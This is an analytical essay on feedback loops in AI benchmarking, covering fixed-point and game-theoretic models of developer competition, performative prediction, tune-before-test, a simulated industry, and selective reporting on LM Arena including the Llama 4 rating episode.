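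Charts of benchmark progress often show the highest score published so far. This record can never fall or exceed the maximum possible score, so it must converge to some value, whatever produces the scores. Similarly, the highest result in a long series of die rolls will settle at six, although no roll affects any other. The levelling off of record scores is therefore not evidence for a reflexive theory. The theory would have to predict something that record-keeping does not guarantee, such as the level at which scores settle or the ratio between successive gains.

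### A settled score with many possible capabilities

The stability of *s* says nothing yet about capability. Splitting each gain as before, with a share *p* going to benchmark-specific skill, gives a pair of rules:

*c*ᵢ₊₁ = *c*ᵢ + (1 − *p*)*k*(*L* − *c*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

*b*ᵢ₊₁ = *b*ᵢ + *pk*(*L* − *c*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

Both quantities stop changing when *c* + *b* = *L*. On a graph of *b* against *c*, this condition is a straight line, and every point on it is a fixed point. A model with capability 0.95 and no benchmark-specific skill is on the line, and so is one with capability 0.40 and benchmark-specific skill 0.55.

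The point where the loop reaches the line depends on its starting values and on *p*. If it starts at *c* = 0.40 and *b* = 0, it has 0.55 points to gain, and a share 1 − *p* of those points adds to capability.

| Share of gains that is benchmark-specific, *p* | Final published score | Final capability | Final benchmark-specific skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
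| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

A loop with two quantities has two multipliers, one for each of two directions in which a disturbance can push it. Here they are 1 − *k* and 1. The multiplier 1 − *k* applies to disturbances that change the total score, because developers see the score fall short of the ceiling and close the gap, as before. The multiplier 1 applies to disturbances that exchange *c* for *b* without changing the total. Nobody sees a change in the score or responds to it, so the disturbance neither grows nor shrinks.

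Suppose the loop has settled with *p* = 0.6, capability at 0.62 and benchmark-specific skill at 0.33. If a developer's next model had 0.10 less capability and 0.10 more benchmark-specific skill, it would still score 0.95, and developers would have no reason to restore the lost capability in later models. Suppose instead that the developer removes leaked answers from its training data, so that *b* falls by 0.10 and the score drops to 0.85. Later models regain the 0.10, but only 0.06 of it is benchmark-specific. The score therefore returns to 0.95, while capability settles at 0.66, permanently above its earlier 0.62.

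Kwong calls a fixed point stable if a loop that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the loop also returns to it. The published score is asymptotically stable at 0.95. The division between capability and benchmark-specific skill is stable but not asymptotically stable, so small chance shifts in it can accumulate over many generations because nothing corrects them.

### When test preparation spreads by imitation

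Developers copy each other's methods, so the share of test preparation may depend on how common it already is. Another invented rule shows what could follow. In each round, *p* becomes

*p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(*p* − 0.4)

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when both kinds of work are common. It is 0 when everyone works the same way, because there is nothing different to copy. The last factor determines whether preparing for the test spreads. It spreads when *p* is above 0.4, because so many developers prepare that the rest look weak beside them. Below 0.4, developers copy those who improve capability instead.

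The value of *p* stays the same when any of the three factors is 0, which happens when *p* is 0, 0.4 or 1. The rule gives each round's *p* directly from the previous round's, so its slope replaces Kwong's product.

| Fixed point | Slope of the rule | A small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | dies away |
| 0.4 | 1.24 | grows |
| 1 | 0.4 | dies away |

Kwong expects stable and unstable fixed points to alternate in this way when φ is close to the inverse of *f*, though he calls his explanation non-rigorous. Simon's square makes the pattern easy to see for a rising curve. Where the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, its slope is less than 1. Before it can cross from above again, it must cross back from below, where its slope is greater than 1.

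Two industries that start on opposite sides of *p* = 0.4 will move apart. From *p* = 0.3, the share falls to 0.16 after five rounds and 0.03 after ten. From *p* = 0.5, it rises to 0.70 and then 0.97. A single benchmark shows little of this divergence, because developers gain most of the available points in the first few rounds, before their habits have changed much. With *k* = 0.5, capability ends at about 0.80 in one industry and 0.66 in the other, compared with 0.785 and 0.675 if *p* had stayed at its starting value.

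The habits matter more for the next test. Suppose that after ten rounds both industries turn to a harder benchmark, on which their models again start with 0.40 of capability and no benchmark-specific skill. Published scores in both industries climb to 0.95 at the same pace, but capability reaches about 0.94 in one and 0.41 in the other. Guala warns that nobody may know where the tipping points are. That is a particular problem here, because the scores are the same on both sides of this tipping point.

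A temporary measure could have a permanent effect in such a loop. If evaluators or customers pushed *p* from 0.5 to 0.35 for a single round, imitation would then take it to 0. A push of the same size from 0.7 to 0.55 would only cause a delay.

### Stability in performative prediction

Perdomo and his colleagues developed a much more general theory of loops between predictions and outcomes. In their opening example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. They call such predictions performative.

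In their notation, θ stands for the numerical settings of a predictive model. *D*(θ) is the distribution of cases, here applicants and their repayments, that appears once the bank uses that model. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) is a number for how badly the model does on a case *z*. A model θ\* is performatively stable if

θ\* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ\*)

E means an average, and "arg min" means the settings that make that average smallest. So a stable model is the best available model for the data that its own use produces. If the bank retrained on those data, it would get the same model back, so the model is a fixed point of retraining.

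The bank can look for a stable model by retraining again and again, each time on the data that the last model produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model does. If two models' settings differ by a distance *d*, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε*d*. If each distribution were a pile of earth, this difference would be the least work, amount times distance, needed to reshape one pile into the other. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to the settings) can change when the data or the settings change. The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply away from the best model, so a small change in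 the data cannot shift that model far.

Each retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. ε limits how far a change in the model moves the data, and β/γ limits how far a change in the data moves the best model. As with Kwong's slopes, their product must be less than 1 for the fixed point to be stable. The conclusion is stronger than Kwong's because these limits apply to every pair of models, whereas his test applies only near one point.

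All three conditions are needed. For example, Perdomo and colleagues describe a loss that is linear in θ, so γ is 0. The model at θ = 0 is stable, but retraining from any other point soon jumps back and forth between 1 and −1, however small ε is.

A benchmark differs from this setting in who adjusts. The closest match is strategic classification, in which people adapt to a known decision rule. For example, loan applicants might open or close credit accounts to improve their rating without becoming any more likely to repay. In a benchmark, the evaluator corresponds to the bank, the scoring rule to the model, and developers to the applicants. An applicant who improves only the rating is like a developer with *p* = 1. Retraining would mean that the evaluator revises the test after seeing how developers have adapted. In the illustration the test never changes, so the theorem does not apply there.

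Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the basic framework also has no memory, so using the same model twice produces the same data twice. Developers, however, keep much of what they have learned, so the models tested on an unchanged benchmark are better prepared every year. Later researchers have relaxed the no-memory assumption.

### Predictions that are self-consistent and bad

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber. The data that the bank collects give it no reason to change its model, because the model helped to produce them. Another model would produce different data and might do better on them. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data it produces.

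They illustrate the difference with a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, for example, that the chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% then produces a 75% chance of heads, so it is accurate and stable. Its average squared error, the usual penalty in such problems, is 0.1875. A forecast of about 83% raises the chance of heads to only about 77%, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, and this outweighs its inaccuracy.

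The gap in that example is small, but Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that it can be as large as possible. The paper first answers the objection about jumps by showing that a forecaster who may choose at random between several predictions can always make them match the outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond. Perdomo then considers an event whose probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower when it is above 50%. No single forecast matches the resulting probability. A forecaster who chooses at random, with equal chances, between 50% and slightly more than 50% is right on average, and no test that varies smoothly with the forecast will detect a noticeable error. Yet the average squared error is about 0.25, which is as bad as any forecast can do in this situation. A forecaster who always announced 0% would make the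 event happen 1% of the time and have an average squared error of 0.01.

Random forecasts don't help an evaluator much, since the evaluator has to report the score a model got. The warning about self-consistency applies more easily. If customers expect the next leading model to score 0.95 and it does, their forecast is perfect, and in the illustration it would be equally perfect at any value of *p*.

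Hardt reaches a more hopeful conclusion about what retraining preserves. In his basic model, the average outcome is α*f*\* + β*h*, where *h* is the published prediction and *f*\* is a "stable signal", something that the prediction cannot affect, such as the quality of a video. The weights α and β give the strength of each influence. This β measures feedback and has nothing to do with the smoothness above. If the forecaster retrains with a penalty δ on large predictions, the next prediction is

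(α*f*\* + β*h*)/(1 + δ)

The multiplier is β/(1 + δ), and when its absolute value is below 1, predictions settle at α*f*\*/(1 + δ − β). The village supper has the same form, with α*f*\* = 20, β = ½ and no penalty. If β were 1, attendance would grow by twenty people every week and there would be no fixed point. A large enough penalty restores a fixed point for any positive β, and so does rescaling the predictions to a standard size after every round.

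The predictions settle at a multiple of the stable signal, so they rank items correctly even though their level may be wrong. According to Hardt, even if clicks on an item depended 90% on how prominently a website displayed it and 10% on its quality, repeated retraining would eventually settle on quality. One might hope that benchmark rankings would survive heavy test preparation in the same way.

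That hope requires the feedback to be about equally strong for everyone. Hardt also works out the case where its strength varies, and each prediction then settles at its own multiple of the signal. Suppose a cook has 20 regulars and is so good at publicity that three quarters of last week's diners also come back for the reputation. A better cook has 30 regulars, but only half of last week's diners come back for the reputation. Attendance settles at 80 for the first cook and 60 for the second. A developer who is good at test preparation could overtake a more capable rival in the same way.

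The stable signal also has to influence the outcome in every round. In the illustration, the next score depends on the distance to the ceiling, not on capability. Every developer that keeps closing the gap ends at 0.95, so there is no ranking for retraining to preserve.

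## Adding competition between developers

So far the loop has had one published score and a fixed response to it. Real developers choose how hard to work on a benchmark, and the choice depends on their rivals. A score of 0.90 is worth more when the next best model has 0.85 than when another has 0.93. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of the leader on LM Arena handled 70% of the traffic in their data from the marketplace OpenRouter.

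Developers can also compete for first place on more than one leaderboard. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) assigns each developer a separate payoff for topping each of several leaderboards, such as one restricted to models that anyone can download. A developer may then submit a model that has no chance of leading overall. Nobody seems to have measured what a place in a ranking is worth to a developer, so the models of competition below assume a value.

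### Nash equilibrium as a fixed point

Suppose that two developers compete for first place, which is worth as much to each as 10 units of work. (The numbers are invented.) Each has already done 1 unit. If their totals are *y* and *z*, the first developer's chance of coming first is its share of all the work, *y*/(*y* + *z*). Its expected gain, less the cost of any new work, is

10*y*/(*y* + *z*) − (*y* − 1)

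The *y* that makes this largest, for a given *z*, is the developer's best reply:

*y* = √(10*z*) − *z*

The best reply to a total of 1 is 2.16. If both developers move to 2.16, the best reply becomes 2.49. If both then move to 2.49, it becomes 2.50 and stays there. At 2.50 neither developer can gain by changing only its own total, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

Finding a Nash equilibrium therefore also means finding a fixed point, which here is a pair of choices that stays the same when each developer makes a best reply to the other. Kwong's test applies too. Each best reply has a slope of zero at 2.50, so small errors vanish almost at once. By then each developer has spent 1.5 units and has the same even chance of coming first as at the start.

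### Why a ranking by score may have no equilibrium

A leaderboard awards first place to the higher score, however small the margin, and not in proportion to effort. Suppose the stakes are the same, but the higher total now wins for certain, and developer A's better model gives it a head start worth 2 units of practice. Each new model needs its own practice, and each developer overtakes the other by one unit whenever doing so leaves it better off.

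A's head start puts it ahead 2 to 0 when neither developer practises. B does 3 units of practice and takes the lead. A does 2 units and reaches 4, B raises its practice to 5, and they continue until A is doing 8 units and reaches 10. B would now have to do 11 units to win a prize worth 10, so it gives up. A no longer needs to practise, so it stops and its score falls back to 2. B can then win with 3 units again, and the cycle restarts.

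*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses a general version of this contest. The benchmark's designer first decides how to run the test. Developers then simultaneously choose how much effort *e* to put into benchmark-specific gains. A model with capability θ gets the score *v*(θ, *e*), and its developer incurs the cost *c*(*e*). The model in place *r* earns a reward *R*ᵣ that depends only on its place.

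The assumptions about cost are that zero effort has zero cost and that each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the last. At equal effort, the more capable model is assumed to score higher. Effort is also assumed to have diminishing returns, with scores eventually leveling off. The last assumption is that the extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

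Suppose developers had reached an equilibrium in which weaker model B ranked above stronger model A. B's developer must think the higher rank is worth the cost of raising B's score from A's level to its current one. By the last assumption, A's developer could raise A's score to B's level with no more additional effort, and at no greater cost, so it would want to do so too. But in equilibrium, no developer wants to change. Any equilibrium must therefore rank the models by capability, apart from ties.

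But then the developer in last place gets nothing for its effort, so it does better to stop. The developer just above no longer needs any effort to stay ahead, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer further up the table. In the only possible equilibrium, nobody prepares for the test.

It holds only if nobody is then tempted to start. Let *e*ᵣ be the least effort that would lift the model in place *r* above its neighbour. Equilibrium requires, for every place below the first,

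*c*(*e*ᵣ) ≥ *R*ᵣ₋₁ − *R*ᵣ

If even one developer can overtake for less than the higher place is worth, there is no equilibrium. In the example, B spends just over 2 units to overtake and gains 10. The contest resembles an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest gets the prize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) note in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that such auctions have no equilibrium in fixed bids either.

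*Leaderboard Incentives* claims in its abstract that current benchmarks induce games with no Nash equilibrium, which is a stronger claim than the theorem. An ordinary benchmark does have an equilibrium if overtaking a competitor takes more effort than it is worth. Chen and colleagues suggest that overtaking is most tempting where models have similar scores, as on old benchmarks that most leading models have nearly mastered. But overtaking is easy there only if the models are also close in capability, because each extra point takes more work near the ceiling.

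The temptation also depends on how rewards are distributed across the ranking. When only first place is rewarded, the temptation is concentrated at the top. When the top ten models get equal rewards, it is strongest around tenth place. When rewards decline gradually with rank, a developer gains little by moving up one place.

### Developers who keep each other guessing

The theorem also covers only pure strategies, in which each developer chooses a single level of effort. An equilibrium may still exist if developers randomize their effort, so that a rival can't tell what it has to beat.

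Economists have solved similar games. Siegel's *Head Starts in Contests* (2011) studies contests in which several players with different starting positions compete for equal prizes, much like a leaderboard that rewards the top few places. For a large class of these contests, it finds exactly one randomised equilibrium after ruling out choices that are never better than some alternative. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) similarly proves that a contest between identical producers whose rewards depend on rank has one randomised equilibrium in which they all behave alike.

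In the solution to the example, A relies on its head start alone with probability 0.2, and otherwise practises enough to reach a total chosen uniformly at random between 2 and 10. B does no practice with probability 0.2, and otherwise chooses its total in the same way as A. On average, A does 3.2 units of practice and B does 4.8. Siegel found the same pattern in all-pay auctions with head starts, where stronger players win more often but spend less.

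A has the stronger model but comes first in only 52% of generations, even though each developer is making the best choice it can. So the result that an equilibrium ranks models by capability does not extend to randomised strategies. The developers keep changing their choices at this equilibrium, and only the probability of each choice stays constant.

Real developers presumably don't choose their training budgets at random, but the randomness can also represent what rivals don't know about each other. A developer that keeps its plans secret looks to its rivals much like one that chooses its budget at random.

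### Giving every model the same practice

*Leaderboard Incentives* offers the benchmark designer a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator trains every model on the same material for the benchmark, by an amount Δ, before scoring it. A model whose developer has already made effort *e* scores *v*(θ, Δ + *e*). This is rather like giving every pupil the same past papers before an exam, so that private coaching adds little.

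Under the assumptions above, more tuning never makes overtaking easier. If Δ is large enough that no developer can profitably move up a place, there is an equilibrium in which nobody prepares. This is the only pure-strategy equilibrium, and it ranks models by capability because every model has had equal practice. Chen and colleagues do not investigate whether randomised equilibria also exist.

To see how much tuning might be needed, the researchers trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of downloadable models, on nine benchmarks and used model size as a proxy for capability. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, 18 additional training steps would have been enough to change one place in the ranking. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, the same change would have taken 384,668 more. The researchers got the larger figure by extending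 a fitted curve far past the end of the training runs. On HellaSwag, smaller models never caught up with larger ones, so developers of the smaller models would have had no reason to try.

The amount of tuning also depends on how much a higher rank is worth. In one example, Chen and colleagues suppose that moving up is worth 1,000 training steps, and calculate that about four steps of equal tuning would discourage developers from trying. That number is low mainly because the stronger model in the pair learned about three times as fast from the same practice. If both had learned equally fast, the formula would give about 73 steps. Developers with similar models would probably be closer to this second case.

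The general assumptions don't guarantee that any amount of tuning will be enough to end the contest between A and B. In that example, the published score depends on the total of capability and practice, and A's better model is worth exactly 2 units of practice. The example satisfies all the assumptions if the score rises ever more slowly with the total and levels off at a ceiling. But equal tuning adds the same amount to both totals, so B can still overtake A with just over 2 more units of practice.

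A stronger model can lead at every level of effort while its lead shrinks towards zero, as it does here. Leading at every level therefore doesn't guarantee that fully tuned models rank by capability, although Chen and colleagues argue that it does. Tune-before-test works when capability contributes something that practice cannot replace. The fitted curves for Qwen2.5 show such a contribution on most of the nine benchmarks, at least between models of very different sizes.

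### How sharply the ranking reacts

Raman and colleagues replace rank with win rate, the chance that a model beats a rival in a head-to-head comparison. Investment in their model also buys capability, where effort in *Leaderboard Incentives* buys only benchmark-specific skill. For two developers with one capability each, the first developer's payoff is

σ(*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)) − cost of *x*₁

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the investments, *f* turns investment into capability, and σ turns a difference in capability into a chance of winning. If σ is the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−τ*d*)) for a difference *d*, then τ sets how sharply the chance of winning changes with *d*. With a very large τ, the slightly better model nearly always wins, so win rate depends almost entirely on rank.

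Their main theorem on existence gives a condition under which a pure equilibrium must exist. For one capability, each further unit of cost must be at least as high as the last, and at every level of investment

−*f*″/(*f*′)² ≥ the largest value of σ″/σ′

The left side measures how fast returns diminish, and for a logistic curve the right side equals τ. If investing *x* produces capability *a* log(1 + *x*), the left side is 1/*a*, so the condition becomes *a*τ ≤ 1. The contest that settled at 2.50 has *a* = 1 and τ = 1, so it meets the condition with equality.

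The condition ensures that a developer's payoff never has two separate peaks. The developer's best reply therefore changes smoothly with the rival's investment, and a theorem related to Brouwer's guarantees a fixed point. If the payoff had one peak at "do nothing" and another at "overtake", a slight change in the rival's investment could make the best reply jump from one to the other, and there might then be no fixed point.

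Raman and colleagues show how this happens when returns do not diminish, so *f*(*x*) = *x*. With a cost of 1 per unit and a sharpness of 8, the logistic curve has a slope of 8/4 = 2 when both developers invest the same amount. A little more investment then brings in twice what it costs, so each developer wants to invest more than the other, and no equal pair of investments can be an equilibrium.

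An unequal pair fails for a different reason. The trailing developer's returns increase as it catches up, so it should either overtake or invest nothing. If it invests nothing, the leader's best choice is 0.22, but then the trailing developer does better by overtaking with 0.44. The table lists the best replies that follow.

| Rival's investment | Payoff from investing nothing | Best payoff from overtaking | Best reply |
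|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0 |

After the last row, the sequence repeats. At a sharpness of 4 or less, extra investment would never bring in more than it cost, so both developers would stay at zero. This outcome is an equilibrium even though returns don't diminish, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

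The same game appears in the economics of war, where the chance of victory depends on the difference between two armies' resources. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proved that if the sides may randomise, the game always has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which each side uses a finite number of investment levels. Solving his conditions numerically for a sharpness of 8 and a cost of 1 gives an equilibrium in which each developer invests nothing about a third of the time, 0.24 about a quarter of the time, and 0.56 otherwise. Each developer spends 0.30 on average but still wins half of the comparisons, as it would if neither invested.

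Developers would not need to solve any equations to reach the equilibrium. Ewerhart supposes that each side looks at how often its rival has chosen each investment level and makes the best reply to those frequencies. The frequencies then converge to the equilibrium. A developer following this rule would never settle on a single level, but an observer with enough history could accurately describe how often it chooses each one.

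With more than two competitors, some may not randomise. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, found that when chance plays a large or moderate part in the outcome, no player randomises in equilibrium and at most one invests. When chance plays a small part, some players randomise, but not necessarily all.

### Similar models or specialists

Where a pure equilibrium exists, Raman and colleagues compare the kinds of models developers build by looking at the proportions between each developer's capabilities. Two developers have similar profiles if both are, say, twice as good at mathematics as at coding, even if their overall levels differ.

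If all developers turn investment into capability in the same way, and the condition for existence holds, there is an equilibrium in which they all make the same choices. Developers with nearly identical methods produce nearly identical models, as long as small differences between developers don't cause large changes in their choices.

Developers with different strengths can settle on different specialities. In an example from the paper, two capabilities count equally, each developer is four times as productive in one as in the other, and investment costs 1/18 per unit. In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its stronger capability and nothing in its weaker one. A little more investment in the stronger capability would return 1/18 per unit, just covering its cost, while the weaker one would return only 1/36, so neither developer has a reason to change. If each developer were more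 than half as productive in its weaker capability as in its stronger one, complete specialisation would no longer be an equilibrium.

Different methods can still produce similar models. In another of their examples, the second capability counts for 65% of the result. The two developers rely mainly on different kinds of investment, each choosing the kind that best improves that capability, and their profiles end up almost identical. Similarly, if a leaderboard gives coding the most weight, two laboratories might both become strong at it, one by buying better data and the other by running more reinforcement learning.

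Gaps between developers' capability levels all shrink towards zero if, in every capability, a trailing developer closes at least a fixed share of its gap to the leader each period, and if the returns to investment fade towards zero as investment accumulates. Trailing developers catch up at this rate if, among other conditions, they keep enough room to improve and customers reward every capability. Each developer in this part of the model considers only the current period, so it never holds back now to gain an advantage later.

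### A simulated industry

Games with two developers leave out most of the people who respond to scores. Dave and colleagues chose a simulation because equations become unmanageable with so many different participants. Their simulation has six developers, 51 groups of customers and four kinds of funder. Each developer has six capabilities, including reasoning, knowledge, coding and safety, and divides its budget every month among research, safety and product work. A change of plan takes full effect only after three months.

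A benchmark in the simulation is a set of weights on the six capabilities. Developers can't see the weights, but they start with a rough idea of them and learn more from their scores. Four benchmarks exist at the start, and nine more arrive over 40 months. Language models make the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

The main experiment compares public benchmarks with private ones. For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a developer's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matches best. In runs with language models, making every benchmark private narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. In the rule-based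 version, the gap changed in the same direction as in the language-model runs on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

The cause was a side effect of privacy in the simulation, where a private benchmark's weights differ slightly from those of its public version. The clinical benchmark mainly rewards knowledge, but some of that weight moved to reasoning in its private version. Developers had become better at reasoning than at knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded reasoning more. To use invented figures, a developer with 0.7 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge would score 0.02 higher if a tenth of the weight moved from knowledge to reasoning, even though its model had not changed.

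This result depends on the developers' responses as well as the weights. When Dave and colleagues applied the private weights to the developers' starting capabilities, they got the wrong direction for three benchmarks. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When the opening four included a test of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. The researchers chose the weights and customers' needs, and they offer the findings as hypotheses for others to test on real leaderboards. But the findings give a reason to check that a secret test rewards the same abilities as the public test it replaces.

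### Scores at the ceiling, choices in motion

In one 40-month simulation run that Dave and colleagues describe in detail, developers spent between roughly 10% and 44% of their budgets on safety, and their ranking by safety share changed repeatedly. Published scores could not fall during the run because the simulation reports only each developer's best score so far.

Scores can approach a ceiling while choices keep changing even without that rule. Suppose that A and B from the ranking contest learn each other's methods after every generation, so that both begin the next one with 5 more units of practice. If *t* is a model's total, including any head start, let its published score be

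0.95 − 0.55 × 2^(−*t*/10)

A model with no head start and no practice scores 0.40. After 12 generations, each developer has at least 60 units before doing any new work, and every score is within one percentage point of the 0.95 ceiling. On a chart, the benchmark would appear to have settled.

The contest between the developers is the same as in the first generation. A has a head start of 2 units, first place is worth 10, and neither developer wants to stick to a fixed level of effort. A still puts in 3.2 units of effort on average and B 4.8, and B's weaker model comes first 48% of the time. Because all this effort is practice for the test, the models are no more capable than when they scored about 0.40.

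By the twentieth generation, a lead of 5 units is about two questions on a test as long as MMLU, so customers might well stop caring who is ahead. If the value of first place fell below 2 units, overtaking would no longer be worthwhile for B, and both developers would stop practising. The more capable model would then always lead.

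## Checking how the published scores were selected

Developers choose which results to publish, and that choice changes what rivals believe even when no model has changed. The loop described so far leaves this choice out, because it treats each published score as the result of one test of the model that customers can buy. Before fitting the loop to data, an analyst should find out which benchmarks developers reported, how many versions of each model they tried, what settings they used, and who had seen the tasks beforehand.

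### Which benchmarks developers report

In a 2026 study for the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. In 112 of these, the developer highlighted at least one benchmark, for a total of 231 different benchmarks. Of the 231, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%.

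A series of scores taken from announcements therefore has large gaps, even for the most popular test. Random gaps would do no harm, but a developer may leave out a benchmark because its model did badly. The developer may also have moved on to a harder test, or the benchmark may be irrelevant to the product. Baack and colleagues can't tell which of these reasons applies. They also excluded technical reports and model cards (the longer documents that accompany a release), which probably contain some of the missing scores.

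Developers also choose how to describe a test. LiveCodeBench presents itself as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements described it that way, while others listed it under headings such as reasoning. An analyst who collects "reasoning scores" from announcements may therefore include results from a coding test.

### How many versions they tried

The best-documented case of choosing among versions comes from LM Arena, also known as Chatbot Arena and now just Arena. It isn't strictly a benchmark, because visitors ask their own questions, but developers publish its ratings as they do benchmark scores. Visitors compare two unnamed models and vote, and a statistical model converts the votes into ratings. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of their comparisons, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

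In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested several unreleased variants of a model at once, under false names, and could then publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private variants to Meta (43 including the separate image leaderboard) and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

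Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they used its models to test how much a second try helps. They submitted the same model twice without telling the operators. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The operators correctly objected that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. A 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual, but the objection doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who may keep the higher of two ratings benefits from such chance differences.

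### The best of 27

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 10 points, which is about what a margin of error of 20 points implies. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, each variant has a 97.4% chance of scoring less than 19.5 points above its true level. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.974²⁷, or about one half. So about half the time, the best rating is at least 19.5 points too high.

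The average excess is slightly larger. For *n* variants with standard error σ it is

σ × ∫ *x* · *n* · *g*(*x*) · *G*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

where *g* is the height of the bell curve at *x* and *G* is the area under it to the left of *x*. Any of the *n* variants could be the best, *g* gives the likelihood of its error, and *G*ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the others did worse. For 27 variants the integral is 2.00, so the developer can expect to publish a rating 20 points above the true one.

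| Variants tested | Average excess of the best, standard error 10 | Average excess of the best, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

A competitor that tested only one model would score 5 points below the highest of the 27 on average, even if its model were truly 15 points better than any of them. Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra tries. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. If the provider could hide the other two results, its published score would still be 8.5 points too high on average.

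### What the operators replied

In its published reply, Arena estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The table gives the same figure for a standard error of 5, so the two sides disagree more about how many votes a rating is based on than about the arithmetic. Quadrupling the number of votes halves the standard error. A standard error of 10 requires around 1,200 votes if opponents are evenly matched and their ratings are known.

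*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports much larger gains from a simulation. It gives about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which can't both describe the same simulation. Arena objected that such gains depend on how widely the researchers had assumed the variants to differ. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation confuses picking a lucky variant, whose rating will fall with fresh votes, with picking one that voters prefer. Helping developers find the variant voters prefer is part of a benchmark's job.

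Luck and real voter preference can both raise the top score. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants also vary, with a typical spread of 10 points around their mean. On average, the best measured rating is then about 28 points above that mean. Half of that gap is luck, which fresh votes would remove, and the other 14 points are a real difference in what voters prefer.

Even a real difference may reflect benchmark-specific skill. A variant that flatters users or writes longer answers can consistently win genuine votes without being better at the tasks people bring to it.

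### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4, it advertised a rating for a different version of the model from the one people could download. Its 5 April announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the two models being released. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that this rating was high enough for second place.

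The operators then released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). When they tested the downloadable version, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of them already fairly old, according to Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

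Meta had labelled the model as experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted to the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had also said that he'd had almost nothing to do with the company's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have known this first-hand.

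Meta was testing 27 private variants in the month before the release, but Singh and colleagues never saw the private ratings, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the 1417 was luck. The downloadable version scored lower by more than the best-of-27 calculation can explain, and the customised style is a more likely cause.

### What changed in the rules

The policy seems to have been only partly public. LMSYS (2024), the organisation that then ran the site, announced in March 2024 that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants of a model, which suggests that the earlier text had not made this clear. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* includes that statement, along with a public list of retired models from June 2025.

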